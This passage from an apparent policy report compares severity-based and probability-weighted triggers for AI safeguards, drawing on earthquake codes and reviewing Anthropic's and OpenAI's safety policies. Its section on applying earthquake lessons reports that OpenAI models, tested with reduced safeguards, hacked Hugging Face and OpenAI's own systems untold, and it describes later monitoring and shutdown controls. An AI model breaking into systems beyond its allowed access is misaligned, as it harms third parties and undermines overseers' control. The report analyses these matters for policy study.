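The rule still depends on the range. In a choice between buying and not buying, it gives the same answer as comparing the midpoint of the range with the break-even probability, p*. The midpoint here is 2.5%, more than ten times p*. Lowering the bottom of the range from 0.001% to zero would change almost nothing, but under the rule the developer should buy whenever the top exceeds about 0.4%. Whoever sets the highest credible estimate therefore makes the decision, and one alarmed expert may be enough to change it.

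Without a credible upper limit, the rule becomes extreme. Suppose the developer considers only whether the disaster happens. If it buys the safeguard and nothing happens, its regret is the price. If it doesn't buy the safeguard and a disaster happens that the safeguard would have prevented, its regret is $1 trillion minus the price. It should then pay anything up to $500 billion, even if the chance of disaster is one in a billion.

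### Ranking dangers by severity or by estimated risk

A developer that cannot implement every safeguard must also decide which dangers to address first. The model below, which is original to this report, compares ranking dangers by severity alone with ranking them by estimated risk.

Risk is probability times loss, so the logarithm of risk is log-probability plus log-loss. Across the dangers on a list, let log-probability have variance t² and log-loss have variance k². Each estimate of log-probability also contains an error, or noise, with variance s². Assume that probability, loss and error are independent of one another and that the developer knows each loss exactly. The correlation with true log-risk is then

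severity alone: k / √(t² + k²)

estimated risk: √[(t² + k²) / (t² + k² + s²)]

Severity alone does better when

s² > t²(1 + t²/k²)

If t = k = 1, measured in powers of ten, probabilities and losses each typically vary by a factor of ten around their averages. The condition is then s² > 2, which means noise above a factor of about 26. At that threshold, roughly a third of the estimates are too high or too low by more than a factor of 26.

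This is a lot of noise, but estimates for AI could be this noisy. By the same measure, the errors in the five-stage attack estimate described earlier combine to a factor of between 4 and 5 if they are independent, and about 28 if they are perfectly correlated.

The threshold also depends heavily on how much the probabilities of the listed dangers vary. If the dangers are all about equally likely (t = 0.5), severity alone does better once the noise exceeds a factor of 3.6. If their probabilities vary enormously (t = 2), the noise has to exceed a factor of nearly 30,000, because even a very poor estimate can separate a likely danger from an extremely unlikely one.

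A good reply to this argument for severity is that a developer that knows how noisy its estimates are can shrink each one towards the average for similar dangers. It does this by multiplying the estimate's distance from that average, in powers of ten, by t²/(t² + s²). With t = 1 and s² = 2, the multiplier is one third. If such dangers typically have a probability of one in 10,000 and the estimate for a new one is one in 100, the shrunk estimate is about one in 2,200. Ranking by severity and shrunk probability together is at least as good as either simpler method, however noisy the estimates are.

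If the quantities follow bell curves on the logarithmic scale, the correlations also give the share of pairs of dangers that each method puts in the right order. Guessing would get 50%. With t = k = 1, the results are:

| Noise in the estimates | Severity alone | Estimated risk | Risk with shrunk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 75% | 89% | 90% |
| Factor of 10 | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| Factor of 26 | 75% | 75% | 80% |
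| Factor of 100 | 75% | 70% | 78% |

At a factor of 100, the shrunk estimates improve on severity alone by only three percentage points. A developer might reasonably give up that improvement if the estimates took years to produce. But the table gives no reason to ignore a probability estimate that is already available, so a pure consequence trigger needs further justification.

### Unknown noise and interested estimates

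Not knowing how noisy the probability estimates are, and so how much to shrink them, is a weaker reason to rank by severity alone than it may seem, because even very noisy estimates usually deserve a little weight. Suppose the developer gives every estimate a fixed weight of one quarter, so that a tenfold difference in estimated probability counts as less than a twofold one. With t = k = 1, the resulting ranking still beats severity alone until the noise exceeds a factor of about 670.

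Bias is a better reason to use a consequence trigger. A company has most reason to lower the estimate for the product it most wants to release, so bias can change the order of the dangers, whereas halving every probability would leave it unchanged. Cutting the probability of each of five stages by 30%, as in the earlier example, would turn an honest estimate of 1% into 0.17%, just below the break-even figure of 0.2%. Collecting more estimates from people with the same interest would not help, because their errors are in the same direction.

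Severity leaves less room for this, especially if the categories predate the product. A company can still choose a narrow definition of harm or an easy test of ability.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) bases its case for precaution partly on similar human failings. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, and politicians may delay when the costs of protection are immediate and the benefits come much later. Both problems can arise even if the probability is known exactly. The third ground for the principle is the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which economists have argued about for a century.

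### Whether a probability can be unknown

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. The first is calculation, which works for a perfect die. The second is to use the record of past cases. Nobody can calculate in advance the probability of a fire, or of a champagne bottle bursting in the cellar, but the proportion of losses is fairly steady, so the producer or insurer can treat them as a fixed cost. The third is to estimate, when a case is too unusual to group with others, such as a manufacturer's decision to enlarge a factory. Knight thought it meaningless to speak of an objective probability that such a judgement is correct. Estimates of AI catastrophe are mostly of this third kind.

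Knight saw some value in these estimates. According to *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the manufacturer also judges how far to trust his own estimate, and this confidence affects his decision as much as the estimate does. People also judge from experience how far to trust one another's estimates. In the ranking model, a table of a forecaster's past errors would supply s, the figure needed for shrinking. But such records come from events frequent enough to check, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to epidemics.

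The statistician L. J. Savage denied any valid distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman, whom Sunstein quotes, followed Savage in treating people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. On this view, people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign, so a developer's decision to release a model implies an upper limit on the probability it assigns to catastrophe.

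Sunstein replies that somebody could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this does not mean the dogs never face uncertainty. He also cites the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, although nobody would want to act on the number.

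Savage's approach is still useful for catching inconsistencies. Suppose a developer that cares only about expected dollars buys the $1 billion safeguard but refuses an equally effective one at the same price against a $10 trillion loss. It is treating the first danger as more than 0.2% likely and the second as less than 0.02% likely, and it should be able to explain why. The calculation cannot show that either figure is right, and Knight doubted that anyone could know this.

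### Gardiner's conditions for planning on the worst case

If a developer can't trust any probability estimate, it might use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in a 2006 article that Sunstein quotes, illustrates the rule with two options. In the first, you either get $100 or get shot, and in the second, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is clearly more sensible.

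Gardiner does not recommend maximin for every decision. He takes three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls:

- There are no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about what could be gained above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

He adds that the threats must be realistic. He thinks climate change meets these conditions, partly because the cost of stabilising emissions is manageable compared with the possible harm.

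Read literally, maximin can rule out a safeguard because it is unreliable. The $1 billion safeguard works only half the time, so a developer who buys it could still suffer the disaster and lose $1.001 trillion in total, compared with a worst case of $1 trillion without it. Maximin supports protection only where it removes the worst case or makes it less severe.

A developer could avoid this by assuming the worst credible probability instead of the worst outcome. At 5%, the expected loss is $26 billion with the safeguard, including its cost, and $50 billion without it. But somebody would again have to decide which probabilities are credible.

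The condition about gains causes the most difficulty in practice. Sunstein points out that avoiding a catastrophe needs no special principle if it costs almost nothing, but real precautions are often expensive. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing large gains in health, safety and money. He gives the example of a new technology that would bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin would ban it, which makes little sense if society can easily absorb the loss.

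He is less convinced by the common complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because that complaint relies on known probabilities and the rule is meant for cases without them. He concedes that such cases are rare, since regulators can usually estimate at least a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%.

Sunstein (2020) argues in *Maximin* that maximin is generally "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy because it is likely to reduce well-being. The 2024 essay nevertheless accepts strong protective measures when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting for more information would be imprudent. How strong they should be depends on how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and on how much is lost by taking the precaution. A regulator may be able to judge both without knowing the probability.

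A temporary safeguard can reduce the cost of precaution. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and its likelihood unknown, regulators should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Suppose a provisional version of the $1 billion safeguard costs $100 million, and tests run while it is in place would show whether the probability of harm is 0.001% or 5%. If the probability is 0.001%, the developer drops the safeguard and saves $900 million. The provisional version is worth much less if nobody ever removes it, or if no test could reveal the probability.

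Buchak (2023) concludes in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* that risk-avoidance is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than ambiguity-aversion. Ambiguity-aversion means deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are not sharp, while risk-avoidance means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known.

The reason for a safeguard affects what a developer should do as its estimates improve. A precise estimate removes the justification if it was ambiguity, but the justification remains if it was risk-avoidance. Even then, the developer still needs to consider the probability. For example, a developer that gives catastrophic losses triple weight lowers its break-even probability from 0.2% to about 0.07%, and would still reject the safeguard at 0.01%.

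*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single rule. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation. Together they match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and they cannot be ranked from weak to strong. Similarly, a developer may limit access to a model, monitor its use and keep a response team ready, and these measures cannot be ranked either because they protect against different failures.

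### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) reached a precautionary conclusion while still using probabilities. His argument concerns the tail of a probability distribution, which contains the rarest and most extreme outcomes.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In a common version of this assumption, the dollar's value is proportional to c^(−α), where c is consumption and α measures aversion to risk. With α = 2, halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much. If future growth follows a bell curve of known width, the probability of very low consumption falls faster than the value of an extra dollar rises as consumption approaches zero, so the average value of a future dollar is finite.

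People have to infer the bell curve's width from limited data, so nobody knows it exactly. Allowing for the chance that it is larger than it seems turns the curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has a much fatter tail. Farther into that tail, the value of a dollar now rises faster than the probability falls, so the average value becomes infinite.

Weitzman removed the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption. That minimum depends on how much society would pay to avoid its own ruin, much as the "value of a statistical life" measures what people pay to reduce their chance of dying. By the dismal theorem, as this amount grows without limit, so does the average value of a future dollar, however much data people have collected. The average is finite for any particular minimum, but it can depend heavily on how much society would pay, which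 nobody knows.

Simple expected losses can behave the same way. Suppose each tenfold increase in loss makes a disaster only five times rarer. Each step up in size then adds twice as much to the expected loss as the previous one, so the total depends on the largest loss the analyst includes. If disasters instead become twenty times rarer at each step, each step adds half as much as the last and the total soon levels off.

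Weitzman called the result a "generalized precautionary principle", but did not apply it to every terrible outcome. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to put a very small probability on a large asteroid strike. Countless genetic combinations have gone through natural selection, which gives some reason to doubt that modified crops would overrun wild plants. Climate change worried him more because neither records nor theory put a good limit on it. He listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes without assessing them. He also admitted that he did not know how much extra caution the theorem justified.

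### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a strike were one in 10²⁰. Real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

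The tail also has to be fat enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to c^k, and the average value of a future dollar is infinite only if α is at least k + 1. To get some idea of k, he examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With k at about 3, α would have to be at least 4, which is higher than the level people normally show and higher than the 2 used in Weitzman's own illustrations.

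This is the least convincing part of the reply. The records cover 57 years and contain no collapse of the world economy, so we can't infer much from them about how likely one is. Seismologists made a similar mistake when they assumed that the largest earthquake in a short record was the largest possible.

Nordhaus's point about policy is stronger. The theorem concerns how bad the future might be but includes no measure that would improve it. If nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, they should not affect how much people spend on deflecting the others. Similarly, the relevant loss for an AI safeguard is only the part it could prevent. For example, a filter on a company's own product might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe that begins with another company's model.

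He also illustrates a practical test with earthquakes. Suppose a building code covers only earthquakes with at least a 1% annual chance of occurring, and the analyst finds that buildings should be kept 100 metres from a fault. The analyst then repeats the calculation with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance hardly changes, the rarest earthquakes do not matter to the decision. If it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres and keeps growing, there is no best policy.

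A developer could do the same by adding rarer and worse disasters to its own risk model and checking whether the recommended safeguards change. If they soon stop changing, the probability-weighted rule is usable even though the tail is very uncertain. If they keep changing, the result depends on where the developer stopped adding disasters, however precise it looks, and little is lost by using a consequence trigger instead.

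### When protection could also cause a catastrophe

A consequence trigger gives a clear answer only if all the danger is on one side of the choice. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle are "literally paralyzing" because every course of action, including inaction, creates some risk.

Restricting a hacking tool, as OpenAI did with Astra, can also keep it from defenders. Let d be the amount by which the restriction raises the probability of an attack by other means, and suppose that attack would also cost L. The break-even probability becomes

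p* = (C + dL) / (eL)

With the earlier figures, p* doubles from 0.2% to 0.4% when d = 0.1% and rises to 2.2% when d = 1%. A small effect on defenders can therefore outweigh the price of the safeguard.

The choice under minimax regret may also change. If d could be anywhere from zero to 5%, the largest regret from restricting the tool is about $51 billion, while the largest regret from releasing it is still $24 billion. Under this rule the developer should release it, although neither the feared attack nor its estimated probability has changed. Restricting only some users may be better than either option, because it can reduce d without giving attackers access.

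If both options could lead to equally severe disasters, the developer cannot use severity to choose between them. It has to judge which disaster is more likely, even if it can only say that one is probably several times more likely than the other.

### When larger harms are rarer

In the ranking model, severity and probability were unrelated. This assumption is reasonable for buildings, because an earthquake is no more likely to strike a hospital than a storage shed, but it is less reasonable for attacks if causing more harm takes more skill, equipment or luck.

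If probability falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in loss, expected loss is the same at every size and severity doesn't help rank the dangers. If probability falls a hundredfold instead, ranking by severity tends to put the dangers in reverse order of expected loss. Suppose a $1 billion fraud has a 10% chance of happening and a $1 trillion attack has a chance of one in 100,000. The expected losses are $100 million for the fraud and $10 million for the attack, but a developer that ranks by severity deals with the attack first.

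The developer might have other reasons to rank the attack first. Society can recover from a fraud but perhaps not from the attack, and a risk-averse developer gives extra weight to the larger loss. In this example, it would have to weight each dollar lost in the attack more than ten times as heavily as a dollar lost to fraud to rank the attack first.

### When any imaginable disaster qualifies

Anyone can lower the break-even probability by imagining a larger disaster. If the imagined loss is $1 quadrillion, the break-even probability for the $1 billion safeguard falls to one in 500,000, and few people can confidently say that such a disaster is less likely than that.

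A rule that responds to every such story soon becomes unaffordable. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 potential catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser dangers of known probability. If it pays to eliminate the catastrophes first, it may have nothing left for serious harms that are 90% likely. Suppose each of 1,000 imagined disasters would cause $1 trillion in damage, and a safeguard against each costs $1 billion. If each disaster has a 0.001% chance of happening, the society spends $1 trillion for an expected benefit of at most $10 billion.

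The usual solution is a minimum standard of plausibility. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a threat must meet this standard before a greater possible harm can reduce the evidence needed for action. For example, the harm feared from 5G telephone networks is very large, but it seems to have no credible scientific basis, so its size does not justify precautions.

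Opponents of solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, would first need good grounds for taking the feared harm seriously. Even limited further evidence might then be enough to stop the technique's use. Hopster prefers cost-benefit analysis where the probabilities and outcomes are clear, and precaution where they are obscure but serious harm is a real possibility.

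A plausibility standard also makes severity a better guide to the dangers that remain. In the ranking model, removing far-fetched dangers reduces t, the variation in probability, so less noise is needed before severity alone does better. But the standard is itself a judgement about likelihood, and a company can reject an inconvenient danger as implausible just as it can assign it a low probability.

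### Conditions that favour each rule

The two rules lead to the same decision when a severe harm is also clearly likely enough to justify the safeguard. They can differ under the conditions below.

| | A consequence trigger tends to do better | A probability-weighted rule tends to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Range of estimates | On both sides of break-even, with a credible top more than twice that figure | Entirely below break-even |
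| Noise | Very large, with no practical way to shrink the estimates | Small, or known well enough to correct for |
| Source of the estimates | People who gain from a low figure | Independent assessors with a record |
| Cost of protection | Small compared with the loss it could prevent | Large, or it gives up major benefits |
| Danger from protection itself | Minor | Possibly catastrophic |
| Severity and likelihood | Unrelated | Larger harms are much rarer |
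| List of harms | Short, with implausible ones removed | Open to any imaginable disaster |
| Effect of adding rarer disasters to the calculation | The recommended safeguard keeps changing | The recommended safeguard settles |

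## Which earthquake lessons apply to AI, and which do not

Earthquake engineers learned how protections fail mostly by inspecting damaged buildings. AI has not caused a comparable disaster, so the evidence of similar failures in AI safeguards comes from smaller incidents, developers' own admissions and gaps in their rules. This evidence is much weaker for some failures than for others.

### Looking for the same failures in AI

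At Tohoku and Fukushima, experts set the worst case too low because they relied on a short record. The closest AI parallel is the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Nobody had told the models to target the company, and they also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The engineers who built the test environment had apparently planned for less capable models. But the damage was tiny compared with the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so although the incident is good evidence that a developer underestimated its models, it is only weak evidence that developers' worst cases are too mild.

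Most engineers trusted the steel joints that cracked in the Northridge earthquake, and fireproofing then hid the cracks. Anthropic was similarly surprised by a gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous questions. Its August 2026 risk report disclosed that nobody at the company had noticed the gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog rud.is. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". It had switched on its biological classifiers only fifteen months before the report, so the gap may have been there for most of the time they were in use. The comparison is imperfect because an earthquake tested the joints, whereas a gap in a classifier does harm only if a dangerous person finds it.

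The best-documented parallel is protection that leaves a gap, as when AI safeguards cover release but not testing. Olive View hospital had a strong structure, but water damage inside the building still forced staff to evacuate patients. The models that hacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI's governance framework still mainly covers models released outside the company, and covers internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight.

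OpenAI's engineers have since made changes much faster than California's hospitals. By 18 November the company was training models without an internet connection. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These changes took about four months, while the hospitals have had since 1994 to meet their 2030 standard. Software is easier to change than concrete, but there has been little time to find faults in controls this new.

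Most of the buildings that collapsed in Kahramanmaraş were old, but old AI models are a smaller worry. They are usually less capable than new ones, and a developer can add a filter at once to every copy it hosts. Anthropic's risk reports also cover all the models it currently offers to the public, including old ones. Openly released models are harder to deal with, because people who have downloaded one can keep running it whatever the developer or the law later requires.

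Some rules also exempt developers by size. California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed, a technology news site. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year, a rate that Anthropic uses as an illustration in its policy. A new developer could then match a model just above today's limit next year with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ calculations, and the law would not apply. These exemptions are well documented, but no known disaster has resulted from one.

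The evidence for unenforced rules is weaker still. In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Omitting those techniques can make a model look safer than it is. The company judged the risk minimal in every case. Its new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped a fixed safety buffer that one set of tests had not been designed to establish.

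Turkey's amnesties also excused people from a rule they had broken, but they covered millions of buildings that could collapse. Anthropic's lapses were minor, and it disclosed them itself. It also had a plausible reason for the longer interval, since rushed tests are often poor. A more worrying similarity is that nobody outside the company could have forced it to comply.

### Who sets the level

In the United States, government scientists at USGS map the earthquake hazard, committees of engineers turn the maps into design provisions, and states and cities adopt and enforce them. Builders can lobby to change the provisions but can't change them on their own.

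Anthropic tests its own models, writes the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Its Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who oversee the company's mission. OpenAI's leadership also makes the final decisions about its own safeguards.

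TEPCO is a closer precedent for AI developers than any American builder, because it estimated the tsunami height for its own plant and would have had to pay for protection against a higher one. AI developers have the same conflict of interest. GovAI reports that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause.

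Separating the roles does not guarantee a good answer. A Japanese government committee underestimated the Tohoku earthquake, and American code writers kept a cap that allows a high risk of collapse near active faults. But both groups published their maps and formulas, so independent researchers could find and measure the errors.

### Eight revisions of one policy

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023. The policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as the latest. The right-hand column below is a judgement about each revision's main effect, since several changed the policy in more than one direction.

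| Version | Main changes | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; required evidence that a model was well below each threshold; made testing less frequent; turned the threshold for self-replicating AI into a prompt for more tests | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Tightened |
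| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause; turned the strongest security requirements into recommendations; added risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Loosened |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Defined the AI research threshold more clearly; confirmed that the company may still choose to pause | Clarified |
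| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for new biological weapons; refined the rules for updates between risk reports | Clarified |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; guaranteed fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; required disclosure of redactions | Loosened |

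On this count, three revisions mainly loosened the policy, two tightened it, two clarified it and one was mixed. The size of the changes matters more than these totals, and dropping the commitment to pause probably outweighs everything in the "tightened" rows. However, GovAI points out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and is the only frontier developer to explain its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

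Building codes get looser too, as when the risk-targeted maps cut the design forces for Memphis, but they change more slowly. The last two editions of ASCE 7 came out six years apart, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in under five months of 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable in a young field, but it gives outsiders little time to learn whether a rule works before the company replaces it.

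How a threshold is interpreted can matter as much as how it is worded. A doubling in the speed of AI progress, whether actual or only expected, can trigger Anthropic's AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) covers the dispute over whether progress has sped up that much. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97 and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In November, Cotra interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

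On 9 November Anthropic reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true. Anthropic's policy commits it to a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its models has, it is unclear whether Anthropic must get a review, and one of its own officers decides whether it must.

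### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Anthropic's first policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to GovAI, the second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since version 3.0, the main design of the policy has depended on what competitors do.

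Under Version 3.4, if Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads in developing highly capable models, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. Neither promise to delay applies if several developers are close in capability and one of them has weak safeguards.

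Anthropic argues that one company's restraint may not reduce total risk, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. As an invented example, suppose five developers have equal market shares. One is careful and adds 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a catastrophe, and the other four add 0.5 points each, for a total of 2.1. Now suppose the careful developer withdraws and its users spread evenly among the other four. If risk rises in proportion to the number of users, those four add 0.625 points each, for a total of 2.5.

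The result depends on how the others respond. If the withdrawal led them to reduce their own risk by 16%, the total would return to 2.1, and any larger reduction would make the withdrawal worthwhile. There is some reason to expect a response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes competitors adopting a safety practice after a few recruits told them they had chosen Anthropic because of it. GovAI also thinks a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led to collective action.

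Both leading American companies have held back anyway. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says hurt its competitive position, and now proposes limits that all developers would share, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026). Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A company can therefore pause alone, at least for a while. Whether this lowers total risk depends on what the others do in the meantime.

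The competitor clauses partly resemble the scenario cap in American seismic codes. Both can reduce a requirement where the danger is greatest, because the drafters thought the full requirement unreasonable. Both also set a minimum requirement, which for Anthropic's models is the ASL-3 protections, but neither limits the risk that remains.

The earthquake code's cap is a formula with public inputs, so researchers could calculate the risk of collapse that it allows. Outsiders cannot do a similar calculation for Anthropic's clauses, because the inputs are the company's own judgements about its competitors. The cap also has no collective-action argument behind it, because an owner who strengthens a building near the San Andreas fault protects the people inside whatever the neighbours do. Anthropic does have such an argument, which gives it a better excuse for a lower requirement than the code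 committee had.

### Outside checks as of December 2026

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, as GovAI notes, to produce quarterly risk reports. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice are expected to produce similar reports. These duties make developers' reasoning more visible, but their closest equivalent in building would be a law requiring every owner to publish a design level without specifying what it should be.

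Outside reviewers have started to examine the reasoning. METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published it as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Reviews of Anthropic's August report followed in the autumn. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's Trust could have requested a review but had not.

Anthropic had the right to redact any part of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or block its publication, but did neither. METR had much greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the accompanying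 study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because that evidence could have helped other developers move faster. Readers must therefore take more of the conclusion on trust than they would with a hazard map.

OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, published in September, would put more checks inside the company. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but that the debate about them for frontier AI is still young. The Chinese business journalist 卜 describes OpenAI's procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After a team writes its safety case for a training run, a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges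 a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. Auditors would get enough access to check the company's claims, and OpenAI would publish what it learned from serious incidents.

Giving each leader a veto is stricter than requiring a majority vote, and the dissenting report is a good defence against wishful thinking. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

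Several bills on frontier AI are before Congress, but none has become law. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules based on capability. In the meantime, it supports California bills on independent safety assessments (SB 813), standards for AI auditors (AB 1405) and biological threats (AB 1864). Amodei proposes a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the general pace of development. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

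Such a law could divide the work more like building codes do, if the auditors answered to someone other than the developer. The companies' support is encouraging but doesn't guarantee strict rules, because the details will determine how much a developer has to change.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike earthquakes, people who want to misuse a model search for gaps in its safeguards. Anthropic therefore says it cannot make guarantees in a landscape with "continually adaptive attackers". If each new trick has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of success. Attackers also respond to new safeguards, so the number of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones. This makes probability estimates less reliable and favours a consequence trigger.

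But adaptation also makes safeguards less effective, which raises the break-even probability. If attackers switch to other models, so that the $1 billion safeguard against a $1 trillion disaster stops only one attack in ten instead of one in two, the break-even probability rises from 0.2% to 1%. A trigger set without accounting for this could require an expensive safeguard that mostly shifts attacks to other models.

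Developers also create the hazard they are trying to control. People in Memphis have no control over the New Madrid faults, but an AI company decides whether and when to train a more capable model. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the builders' choices change the odds. An estimate of the probability therefore depends on the safeguards it is supposed to help choose. A consequence trigger avoids this circularity, and a developer can apply it before the dangerous model exists. But not building a model also means giving up its benefits, and the larger those are, the more a developer needs some idea of the probability of harm before deciding not to build it.

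Capability changes much faster than earthquake hazard. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives METR's range for the increase as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In an example from Anthropic's policy, the effective scale of its models (computing power combined with efficiency) grows ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year when progress is twice as fast. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one. That buffer would last almost ten months at the normal rate but less than five at the doubled rate, so a test every six months would come too late.

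Fast change is a reason to use a trigger that a developer can test quickly and that takes effect well before the danger point. A detailed probability estimate may be out of date by the time experts finish it. Even a trigger can come too late if it depends on observed progress. Anthropic told investors in November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred.

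A collapsing building mostly hurts the people in and around it, so a city can reasonably choose its own code. An engineered virus or a computer worm can cross borders. If a country would bear only 4% of the $1 trillion loss and counts only its own share, its break-even probability for the same safeguard rises from 0.2% to 5%. It might therefore reject a safeguard that is well worth the cost for the world as a whole. Cross-border harm strengthens the case for basing the trigger on total severity and for common rules between countries. Anthropic recommends that governments harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

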